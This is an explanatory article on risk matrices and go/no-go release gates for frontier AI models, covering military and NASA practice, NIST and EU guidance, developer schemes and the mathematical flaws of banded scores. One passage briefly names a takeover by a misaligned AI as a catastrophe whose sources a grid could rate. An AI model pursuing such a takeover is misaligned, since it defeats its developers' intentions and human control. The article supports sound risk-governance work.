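# Risk matrices and go/no-go gates for frontier AI release decisions

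## What a risk matrix and a release gate are

A risk matrix is a table for rating risks. Its columns are levels of severity, its rows are levels of likelihood, and each cell gives a priority, such as High or Low. A release gate, or go/no-go gate, is a point that a product may not pass until a named person or body approves. Weapons engineers use risk matrices to rate hazards, and space agencies use release gates for rockets. Artificial intelligence companies similarly have to decide whether the risks of each new frontier AI model are small enough for release. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A risk matrix is one way to present its risks to the people who decide.

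### Risk and its assessment

The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses almost the same definition. Severity is the size of the harm, whether in deaths, injuries, environmental damage or money. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period or amount of use.

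Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 5% chance each year of a $2 billion loss is an expected harm of $100 million a year. That is an average over many years, since the full $2 billion loss happens in about one year out of twenty and nothing happens in the rest. A 50% chance each year of losing $200 million has the same expected harm, though a company could budget for it far more easily.

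Risk managers usually assess risk in three steps. In the first, identification, a team lists what could go wrong, for instance that a criminal group uses a model to break into hospital computers. In the second, analysis, the team estimates the severity and likelihood of each item. In the third, evaluation, it compares the results with some standard of what is acceptable. A risk matrix belongs mainly to analysis, where the team uses it to record the two estimates, but it also becomes part of evaluation once somebody attaches priorities or decisions to its cells. The release gate comes after all three steps, when a person with authority approves the model for release or holds it back. NIST points out that failure to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

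### A real grid: MIL-STD-882E

Building a matrix starts with the severity scale. The Department of Defense uses four categories, each covering several kinds of harm. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. One death and a $10 million loss therefore fall in the same column. Someone has to choose such equivalences for any scale that covers more than one kind of harm.

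The standard's likelihood scale has five levels, from Frequent to Improbable, and a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. The mandatory part of the standard defines the levels in words. An Occasional mishap, for example, is "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". An appendix, which is only guidance, adds numbers. The department generally prefers representative data on frequency, but accepts the verbal descriptions when a programme has no such data.

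A probability needs a time horizon or some other measure of exposure. Under the appendix, the programme chooses the measure, which may be mishaps per item over its lifetime, per missile firing, per flight hour or per year of service, and should also state the size of the fleet. This choice can change the rating. A defect with one chance in 10,000 of killing somebody over the life of one vehicle is Remote by the appendix's numbers, and a Remote, Catastrophic hazard is rated Serious. In a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, if the risk in each is independent, the chance of at least one death is about 9.5%, which is Probable, and the rating rises to High. The same problem arises for an AI model with millions of users, because a tiny chance of harm per conversation can be a large chance per year.

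With both scales and the exposure in place, the builder fills in the cells. This is the department's grid, with the money limits for severity and the appendix's numbers for likelihood:

| | Catastrophic ($10m or more) | Critical ($1m to $10m) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1m) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
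| **Occasional** (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The department assigned these ratings cell by cell, without a formula. A Catastrophic hazard is never rated Low, however improbable it is. Engineers can remove it from the grid only by eliminating it, and the department does not count warnings, training or protective equipment as elimination.

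The last part is a decision rule, in which no cell, even one rated High, means "stop". Before a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the appropriate authority must accept the risk. A separate instruction specifies who that authority is. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users, at a level equal to the authority's, must formally agree beforehand. The department defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The 2012 text has been amended once, by Change 1 of September 2023, which a standards catalogue lists as the current version under the title of the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

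### An example grid for AI releases

The military scale would be little use for large AI risks. Its top category begins at $10 million, so a $20 million fraud and a $50 billion attack on a power grid would fall in the same column. The matrix below has wider scales. It is illustrative, and no company uses it. It measures harm only in money, to keep the arithmetic simple, and its time horizon is one year.

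| Likelihood a year | S1: $1–10m | S2: $10–100m | S3: $0.1–1bn | S4: $1–10bn | S5: $10–100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L4:** 10–100% | 4 | 8 | 12 no-go | 16 no-go | 20 no-go |
| **L3:** 1–10% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 no-go | 15 no-go |
| **L2:** 0.1–1% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 no-go |
| **L1:** 0.01–0.1% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each row and column is a band, which is a step on a scale and covers a range of values. A value exactly on a boundary goes into the higher band. A cell's score is the product of its two band numbers, and a score of 10 or more means no-go, which applies to six of the twenty cells. The band numbers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no defined size. Multiplying them is therefore a convention without a mathematical basis, and it can put risks in the wrong order.

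Suppose a team estimates a 5% chance per year that a model helps someone carry out an attack on hospitals that causes $2 billion in harm. That is L3 and S4, for a score of 12, so the team does not release the model. The team then adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code and checks on who gets access, and estimates that they cut the chance to 0.5%. The likelihood falls to L2 and the score to 8, which is low enough for release. Expected harm falls from $100 million to $10 million a year. A conditional go makes sense here, valid only while the filter and the checks stay in place, because the lower score depends on them.

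### How a gate works

The flight readiness review is a well-documented gate in spaceflight. Reviewers examine tests, demonstrations, analyses and audits to determine whether the whole system is ready for a safe and successful flight, according to the NASA definition in *Flight Readiness Review Vehicle and Payload Experiment Criteria*, a guide for school rocket teams. When NASA buys a commercial launch, policy requires NASA management to certify that the rocket and the launch site are ready before liftoff. Such reviews are routine, and NASA (2026) reported one for the Roman space telescope in August.

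A readiness review needs a list of conditions that must be met. NASA's *Hardware Review / Certification Requirement*, which covers a related review for single pieces of equipment, gives an example. The project must have met every requirement or hold a recorded, approved waiver for each one it has not met, and it must have completed the tests that qualify the hardware. Any participant with a concern about flight readiness may file a written request for action, and the board certifies the hardware only after the project has closed all such requests.

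A go/no-go gate is usually one of several. Before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule in 2020, NASA issued its Certification of Flight Readiness after approval at the readiness review, but a later launch readiness review still had to confirm the date (NASASpaceflight, 2020). Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon in 2026, also went through more than one gate. *NASA targets Artemis II crewed moon mission for April 1 launch* (Byrne, 2026) reports that in March NASA's Lori Glaze announced that all the teams had "polled 'go'", and added that work remained in the assembly building and at the pad. This resembles a conditional go. After a further meeting on 30 March, two days before the planned liftoff, NASA declared the mission go for launch, with weather the only possible obstacle left (SpacePolicyOnline, *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting*, 2026).

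The Artemis II managers made their decision without publishing a probability. NASA had put the chance of losing the Orion capsule on the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022 at 1 in 125, but John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, declined to give such a figure for the crewed flight. *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward* (Wattles, 2026) reports that the rocket had flown only once and that Honeycutt doubted anyone understood what these numbers meant in reality. The managers also had to weigh the damage to the Artemis I heat shield, which had come back with cracks and divots. NASA kept a similar shield and changed the capsule's return path to reduce the danger, which some critics thought inadequate.

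So a gate can work without a numerical estimate, as long as the people running it have requirements to check and the power to refuse. It is harder to say whether the Artemis judgement was right, because one flight cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from a risk of 1 in 500. The mission has since flown, and *Cabin leak suspected* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that the crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn.

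NIST describes a go/no-go decision for AI in much looser terms. Its framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out a system's purpose, setting and possible effects, including the likelihood and magnitude of each effect. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out these functions, says that after mapping, users should know enough about a system's effects to make "an initial go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying it. Organisations that decide to proceed then measure and manage the risks, so they can pass this first gate before anyone has tested the system. At the measuring stage they have to meet a stricter condition, demonstrating that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed their risk tolerance, meaning the risk they are ready to bear to reach their goals. The framework is not binding,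 and NIST is now revising it.

### Ranking risks and deciding on a release

A ranking of risks is enough to assign work. If three risks score 9, 6 and 2, the safety team starts with the 9. But a ranking can't determine whether to release a model, because even a harmless model has a top-ranked risk, and a dangerous model's lowest-ranked risk may be too large to accept. A release gate therefore needs a limit that comes from outside the ranking. NIST says its framework can help to prioritise risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It does advise organisations to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Where no law, regulation or sector guideline sets a risk tolerance, it leaves organisations to set their own.

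Using a matrix at a gate also requires likelihoods that are roughly right in absolute terms, while ranking risks only requires them to be right relative to each other. If an analyst overstates every likelihood tenfold, the order of the expected harms stays the same, and the team still works on the right problem first. But the same error can change a decision based on a fixed limit. In the example grid, the hospital attack passes with a score of 8 at 0.5% a year and fails with a score of 12 at 5%.

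Developers can state their limits as capability thresholds or risk thresholds. A capability threshold limits what a model can do. For example, the model must not be able to break into a well-defended network without human help. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. The example grid's rule amounts to a set of risk thresholds. The yearly chance must stay below 10% for a loss in band S3, below 1% for S4 and below 0.1% for S5. The rule sets no limit on the chance of losses under $100 million.

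Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, like the 0.5% in the hospital case. A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps below a limit to allow for measurement errors and later gains in the model's capability. A developer with a limit of 1% a year might refuse to release a model whose estimated risk is above 0.2%, so that the true risk would still be within the limit if the estimate were five times too low.

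## The case for severity-by-likelihood grids at AI companies

The case for grids in AI starts from the experience of aviation, nuclear power and finance, which were managing serious risks long before AI companies existed. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed what AI developers could borrow from these industries. They wrote for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Starting from IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, they chose ten techniques that seemed usable for catastrophic risks, such as the death of several million people.

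They "strongly recommend" three of the ten: the risk matrix, a taxonomy of risks, and the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each. They recommend the matrix because it is easy to use, gives leadership and auditors a clear picture, and puts unlike risks in one table. A company that already tracks lawsuits and stolen trade secrets can enter an AI-assisted pandemic beside them, so that the people who set budgets see all three in the same meeting. The company can also attach rules to the cells, such as always treating a risk in the top band of both scales.

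Koessler and Schuett draw these benefits mostly from the IEC standard and cite no trial in which a grid improved a company's decisions. They call the ten techniques "by no means sufficient" for catastrophic AI risks and want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities as well. They argue that AI companies should not skip the easy step of learning from other industries.

### Adapting the grid to catastrophes

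An ordinary business grid handles catastrophes badly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes the risk matrix in its catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI. The catalogue was written so that standards bodies could copy text from it. Its example matrix rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Likelihood runs from below 1% (1) to above 90% (5), and severity runs from a mild inconvenience to the user (1) to a death or a loss of more than $10 million (5). A 0.9% chance of a pandemic therefore scores 5, the same as a near-certain mild inconvenience. A company that copied these bands would have this problem, though they are only an illustration and the catalogue describes each measure without advising when to use it.

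Two of the changes that Koessler and Schuett propose would help. The first is to add a severity band, "global", above "catastrophic". They had in mind Khlaaf's earlier grid for AI risks, in which a single death already counts as catastrophic. The extra band does little by itself, since on a six-step scale the pandemic would score 6 instead of 5. The second is to give severity more weight than likelihood. A risk in the "global" band could then get the highest priority with only the third-highest likelihood. A risk in the "major" band, two steps down, would get at most the second-highest priority, even at the highest likelihood.

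In the example grid the corresponding cells are S5/L2, which scores 10, and S3/L4, which scores 12. Both cover the same range of expected harm, from $10 million to $1 billion a year, so multiplying the band numbers ranks the more frequent loss higher for no good reason. Koessler and Schuett would reverse the order because catastrophic risks are so uncertain. Another reason to reverse it is that a company can learn from a $500 million loss that happens every few years, whereas it may not get a second chance after a $50 billion one.

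Weighting doesn't help compare catastrophes that have no common unit. Koessler and Schuett accept that a trillion deaths may clearly be worse than 100 million, but they find it very hard to compare either with lasting environmental damage or the effects of mass misinformation. Likelihoods may be just as hard to obtain, and Koessler and Schuett warn that expert forecasts of such events may be highly speculative.

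They therefore suggest that companies could rate the sources of a catastrophe instead. For a terrorist attack with a new pathogen, the entries would be the ways users might get round each of the model's safeguards. For a takeover by a misaligned AI (one that does not do what its developers intended), the entries would be the emergence of particular dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Entries of this second kind make the grid similar to capability tiers, the levels in a developer's series of capability thresholds.

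Sources of risk are easier to study than catastrophes. A developer can pay testers to attack a filter and count how often they succeed, but it can't run repeated trials of an AI-assisted pandemic. Getting past a filter harms nobody by itself, so its severity rating has to come from the pandemic it could lead to. To estimate the chance of that pandemic, an analyst must also combine the chance of a bypass with the chances of the other steps, such as growing the pathogen and releasing it.

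Where likelihood is still too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing it with vulnerability, meaning a weakness that leaves a system open to harm. The rating can be high, medium or low, and depends mainly on which controls exist and how well they work. Raters can assess these controls with a bow tie diagram, which puts the harmful event in the middle, its causes and the preventive controls on the left, and its consequences and the reactive controls on the right. They can also consider whether somebody intends the harm and how fast it would arrive.

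In the hospital case from the first section, the team would assess its safeguards instead of estimating the yearly chance of an attack. It would check whether the filter withstands attempts to get round it, whether the access checks keep criminals out, and whether staff could cut off an attacker in time. The answers could justify more work on a weak filter, but they could not show that the risk is below a limit such as 1% a year, because vulnerability doesn't include how many people will attempt an attack.

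Koessler and Schuett concede that a rating also depends on how finely a team divides its risks. In the example grid, the hospital attack has a 5% chance a year without safeguards and is a no-go. If the team instead lists ten methods of attack, each with a 0.5% chance and the same damage, each scores 8 and passes, although the chance of at least one attack is still about 4.9% if the methods are independent. They suggest describing all risks at a similar level of detail. This makes comparisons fairer, but a team could still divide every risk until all of them pass. They also warn against adding up priorities, since two risks of the lowest priority do not necessarily matter as much as one of the next priority up.

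### The European Union's Code of Practice

European regulation has given the risk matrix a formal role. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those that could do large-scale damage to public health, safety or society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories must do.

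The developer must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk it identifies. It may express the result in words or numbers, as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. Two of the chapter's three examples are matrix entries. One uses verbal bands, "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and the other pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. The hospital attack with its safeguards in place would fit the numerical version, as a 0.1% to 1% chance of $1 billion to $10 billion in damage. Even with a grid, the developer must use estimation methods that are at least state of the art.

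A matrix has a smaller role when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For this step, Samwald and colleagues require measurable risk tiers defined by what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer may include risk estimates in a tier's definition, so a grid could contribute there. The developer may use other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not listed in the Code's appendix. For listed risks, a grid can supplement capability tiers but cannot replace them.

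The developer also has to justify why its criteria keep both each risk and the model's overall risk acceptable. A team that divided an attack on hospitals into ten entries that each pass would therefore still have to justify the total risk.

Acceptance must include a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may bypass or disable the safeguards. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. Gipiškis and colleagues mention structural engineering, where the safety factor for fasteners on critical structures can be four or more. A factor of four would reduce a limit of 1% a year to 0.25%, so the hospital attack, at 0.5%, would be unacceptable.

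A grid records such a margin poorly. In the example grid, yearly chances of 0.15% and 0.9% both fall in band L2, though the first is about a seventh of the 1% limit for an S4 loss and the second is just under it. To keep a margin using bands alone, a developer would have to rule out the whole band below the limit, which for an S4 loss means requiring a yearly chance under 0.1%.

Under the Code, a developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the developer can foresee that they soon won't be, it must reduce the risks before proceeding. Depending on the case, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also add safeguards, then identify and analyze the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable.

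The developer makes this determination itself, but before putting the model on the market it must justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. The report must state which safety margins the developer used, how it reached the decision, whether outsiders contributed, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification. Those conditions work like the terms of a conditional go. Gipiškis and colleagues call judging acceptability arguably the most difficult step in the process, because it is partly moral. They argue that neither the safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral part of the judgement alone, since it should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable.

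### The schemes that developers publish

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks from their models. Cohere and NVIDIA, both on the list, rate risks by likelihood and severity, though neither uses a plain two-way grid with a decision in each cell.

Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, published a chart rating the likelihood and severity of four example harms. Discrimination in summarising job applications is rated High for both, and insecure code is rated Medium to High for both. Stories involving child sexual abuse are rated Low for likelihood and Very High for severity. Code for spreading malware is rated Low for likelihood and High to Very High for severity. The chart does not combine the two ratings into a priority.

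Cohere gives a reason for each rating, which makes the ratings easier to challenge. It rates discrimination as highly likely because of the large body of research on it, but a much-studied harm isn't necessarily frequent. It rates deliberate misuse as unlikely because businesses usually control what employees may do with company tools. That rating therefore depends on the customers' controls, and Cohere notes that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

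*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's more elaborate scheme, in a version that applies from August 2025. NVIDIA defines frontier models as those more capable than any existing model. It was not developing any at the time, but it wanted the scheme to be ready for them.

The scheme has two stages. At the design stage, a preliminary assessment gives each model a risk level from MR1 to MR5. The team rates the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the level. A medical translation model, for example, is MR3 because translation software is MR1 for capability but healthcare is MR3 for use. A frontier model is always MR5 because it has a wide variety of capabilities that nobody has defined in advance.

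The level determines who must approve the model. At MR5 the team must complete a detailed assessment and get approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. At MR4 the team must complete the same assessment and get the business unit leader's approval. At lower levels the engineers document their test results, and at MR3 they also document their safeguards and review the records periodically. Restrictions on use can lower the level, but ordinary safeguards do not. For example, a team can move a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and technically preventing its use outside them.

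In the second stage, the detailed assessment, the team gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

score = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Points for each step |
|---|---|
| **Frequency** | high probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| **Duration** | permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| **Speed of onset** | instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
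| **Detectability** | latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| **Predictability** | random 2, uniform 1, localised 0.5 |

Frequency stands for likelihood and the first bracket for severity. The second bracket adds a third dimension, observability, so that hidden and random hazards score higher than visible ones.

NVIDIA's template for recording an assessment uses the example of a model that produces disinformation in response to adversarial prompts. The hazard's score falls from 49 to 5 after the team blocks toxic prompts to reduce the likelihood, limits the rate of requests to slow the onset, and adds a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect.

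No combination of the published points gives exactly 49, but 48 is possible, and it can fall to 5. Frequency drops from 4 to 1. Severity drops from 4 to 2.5 because speed of onset goes from 2 to 0.5 while duration stays at 2. Observability drops from 3 to 2 because detectability goes from 2 to 1 while predictability stays at 1. The score therefore goes from 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 to 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5. Most of the improvement comes from frequency, so the team would need good evidence that its prompt filter makes a high-probability event very improbable.

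The score has a serious gap as a measure of catastrophic risk. Severity depends on how long a harm lasts and how quickly it arrives, not on the number of victims or the cost of the damage. A sudden, permanent harm to one person has the same severity as one to a million people. The frequency steps also have no percentages or time period. Simkin and colleagues say the exact size of a risk gives little insight and that relative levels across models and hazards are far more valuable. The score may be good enough for such comparisons, but a limit on catastrophic harm would need more, and NVIDIA ties its approval rules to the MR level.

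Supporters of grids can argue that AI companies have adopted few of other industries' practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%, and the "peer ceiling", based on the best any developer achieved across the criteria, was 54%. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies have since published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. A grid with numerical bands and a named approver for each rating would supply the thresholds and the authority. Other methods could too, and neither assessment shows that companies with grids make safer decisions.

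### The practitioners' defence

Many risk managers defend the grid for the conversation it produces. Julian Talbot, a practitioner, has an interest in the method because he has helped build risk assessment software that includes matrices. In *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017), he puts robust discussion first among the benefits and calls it "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". He adds that a grid helps keep risk workshops on track and directs decision-makers to the highest-priority risks.

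Talbot's example is a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first rate a minor injury from slipping on the water as Unlikely. Then they read the old incident reports, find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years, and change the likelihood to Possible. They also realise that an internal committee would probably look into an accident, so they raise the consequence by one step. The overall rating only moves from Very Low to Low, but the team has checked its memory against the records and thought about later effects. Talbot adds that a plumber would cost so little that the company should fix the leak whatever the rating.

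For this to work, he says, the team has to define each risk precisely. A risk statement should name the consequence, the asset in danger, the source of the threat and the event. "Terrorism" is too vague to rate, and "cyberattack" is too vague for an AI model. A usable entry would be a $2 billion loss (consequence) because a criminal group (source) uses the model to shut down (event) hospital computers (asset). Suppose one engineer puts the likelihood at 5% a year and another at 0.5%. Averaging their numbers would hide the disagreement, but if they have to choose one row together, they may discover that only the second engineer assumed the filter would keep working after release. The team can then test the filter.

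Talbot also answers Tony Cox, who argued in 2008 that matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Talbot accepts the point but replies that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He adds that it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list if it needs attention anyway. He believes that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix on its own, and he would combine it with a cost-benefit analysis and a ranking of the possible controls.

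These replies are convincing when the grid is used to produce a list of things to work on. They are less convincing at a release gate, where one step on a scale can change a no-go into a go. Talbot also expects independent teams to reach similar ratings once the definitions are clear, but he gives no data for this, and AI developers have no equivalent of ten years of incident reports to correct a first guess. He describes the matrix as an aid to informed decisions, "not a tool for making decisions". His defence therefore supports using a grid to prepare for the release meeting, but gives little support to a rule that a score of 10 stops the release.

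## How coarse cells can reverse the ranking of risks

A rule that stops a release at a score of 10 works only if higher scores mean greater risks. In the example grid they sometimes mean smaller ones. Suppose a team estimates two risks from a new model:

| | Chance a year | Loss | Expected loss a year | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk A** | 0.9% | $9bn | $81m | L2, S4 | 8 | go |
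| **Risk B** | 1.1% | $1.1bn | $12.1m | L3, S4 | 12 | no-go |

A team that follows the rule holds the model back because of B and accepts A, although A's expected loss is nearly seven times larger. This is a rank reversal, in which the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating. The reversal doesn't depend on measuring risk by expected loss. Anyone who particularly fears large losses would object even more, because A's loss is about eight times B's and its chance is only about a fifth lower.

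The reversal happens because the bands are wide. Both losses fall in S4, which runs from $1 billion to $10 billion, so the large difference between them doesn't affect the score. The probabilities are close but fall on either side of the 1% line, so they get different likelihood scores. Since every band covers a factor of ten, every cell covers a factor of 100 in expected loss. L2/S4 runs from $1 million to $100 million a year, and L3/S4 from $10 million to $1 billion. The scores can rank two risks in the wrong order when both expected losses fall in the overlap between $10 million and $100 million.

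*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the standard critique, uses the term "range compression" for identical ratings given to risks of very different size. In the example grid, a 0.11% chance of a $1.1 billion loss has an expected loss of only $1.2 million, yet it scores 8, the same as risk A. Aviation has a similar problem, according to a Wolters Kluwer article. The International Civil Aviation Organization's example severity table has no category for an accident that kills one or two people, so a user would have to put it in the same category as mass casualties and the loss of the whole aircraft.

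### Multiplying band numbers

Multiplying the band numbers causes another fault in the scores. Like L2/S5 and L4/S3 in the previous section, L1/S5 and L3/S3 cover the same expected losses, here $1 million to $100 million a year, but their scores are 5 and 9. Each band in this grid is ten times the one before, so a step up in severity exactly offsets a step down in likelihood, and cells whose band numbers have the same sum cover the same expected losses. The band numbers of L3/S3, L2/S4 and L1/S5 all add up to 6, but their products are 9, 8 and 5. For a given sum, the product is largest when the two numbers are closest together, so multiplication underrates risks that are very severe and very rare.

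Coarse cells can cause much larger ranking errors than the one between A and B. A 0.09% chance of a $90 billion loss has an expected loss of $81 million and scores 5. A 1.1% chance of an $11 million loss has an expected loss of $121,000 and scores 6. A team that addressed risks in order of score would start with the second, even though its expected loss is almost 670 times smaller.

In this grid, the fault affects the order of work but not the release decision, because the limit of 10 happens to separate the cells whose numbers add up to 6 from those whose numbers add up to 7. If the company lowered the limit to 9 to be more careful, L3/S3 would become a no-go while L1/S5 would still pass.

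*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices, several of which Krisper attributes to this kind of arithmetic. He notes that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", yet multiplying them seems plausible once numbers replace the words.

Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-step scales, the car scores 6 (medium impact, weekly) and the plane scores 4 (very high impact, yearly), even though the plane leaks more oil. He puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200. But half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the reversal is worse than he states.

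The scores are also a poor guide to which safeguards are worth buying. If a filter cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss from 9% to 1.1%, the expected loss falls from $180 million to $22 million, but the score stays at 12. A small improvement from 1.1% to 0.9% reduces the expected loss by only $4 million, but it lowers the score to 8 and turns a no-go into a go. A team that wants to pass the gate therefore has a strong reason to pay for the second improvement, but gets no credit for making only the first. Cox concludes that companies can't allocate resources effectively on the basis of a matrix's categories.

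### Dividing one risk into many

As the hospital attack example showed, a team can turn a no-go into ten passes by listing one risk as ten scenarios. The total expected loss in that example is $100 million a year either way. The rule limits each entry but not the total, so ten separate risks the size of A would all pass, with a combined expected loss of $810 million a year.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) report in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that the international standard on risk assessment contains the same warning against adding up ratings that Koessler and Schuett give. Expected losses can be added up because they have a unit.

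A team can split a risk without intending to cheat. Suppose an attack has a 1.5% chance a year and is equally likely to cause $200 million or $3 billion in damage. One analyst enters the average damage, $1.6 billion, and gets L3/S4, a score of 12 and a no-go. Another enters the smaller and larger losses separately, at 0.75% each. These entries score 6 and 8, and both pass. Neither analyst has made a mistake. Cox argues that there is no objective way to choose a severity category when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

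The choice of what counts as one event can also reverse a ranking. Krisper retells an example of Cox's that uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but each small spill is Negligible and each large one is Marginal or even Critical. The ten-pound leak therefore gets the higher priority, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

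Risk managers also combine entries, which raises their ratings. *Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) recommends considering this once a list has more than 20 or 30 risks, and reports that lists of several hundred usually shrink to between 30 and 50. Combining entries is a sensible way to keep a list readable, but at a gate with a fixed limit, a team that combined the ten hospital scenarios would turn ten passes into a no-go without any change in the model or its safeguards.

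### Cox's three requirements

Cox also worked out the conditions a matrix must meet to be logically sound, and Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument. Green is the lowest rating, red is the highest, and yellow is any rating between them. Both axes run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is its likelihood multiplied by its consequence.

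The most basic requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. Yellow cells can overlap with both. Even this requirement rules out many designs, including any with a red cell in the bottom row or the left column.

Suppose a five-by-five grid has steps of 0.2 and its bottom-left cell is green. That cell includes a risk with a likelihood of 0.19 and a consequence of 0.19, whose size (likelihood times consequence) is about 0.036. The bottom-right cell covers the same range of likelihoods but the worst consequences, so it includes a risk with a likelihood of 0.01 and a consequence of 0.9, whose size is 0.009. If that cell were red, this red risk would be only about a quarter the size of the green one.

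The argument works for any such grid. If a green cell contains a risk of size g, then every cell in the bottom row contains risks with a likelihood below g. Consequences are at most 1, so those risks are also smaller than g, and the cell can't be red. Swapping the two axes gives the same result for the left column.

Weak consistency also means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because likelihood has to fall as consequence rises to keep their product the same. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so if a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, a curve of equal risk would cross it, and some risks on the green side would be larger than some on the red side.

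If a release gate has only two results, a go cell must share an edge with a no-go cell somewhere in the grid, and there will be pairs like A and B near that edge. Moving the bands only changes which pairs are affected. A third result would restore weak consistency. In the example grid, a company could give a conditional go to the four cells that cover $1 million to $100 million. Every go would then have an expected loss below $10 million, and every no-go would have an expected loss of at least $10 million.

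Cox's next requirement, betweenness, is that a small increase in likelihood and consequence should not move a risk straight from green to red. Formally, any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. The example grid fails this test even with the conditional cells. A 0.99% chance of a $990 million loss scores 6, while a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss scores 12, twice as much for an expected loss 2% higher.

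The last requirement is consistent colouring. Ideally, risks of equal size would have the same colour, but this is impossible because curves of equal risk can't follow the straight edges of the cells. Cox therefore applies the requirement only to red and green. A cell should be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The reverse holds for green cells, and cells that lie between red and green or overlap with both are yellow.

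Under the three requirements, the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column or the second row from the bottom may be red. A three-by-three grid with three colours has only one permitted colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with seven green, five yellow and four red. For five-by-five grids, Krisper reports two.

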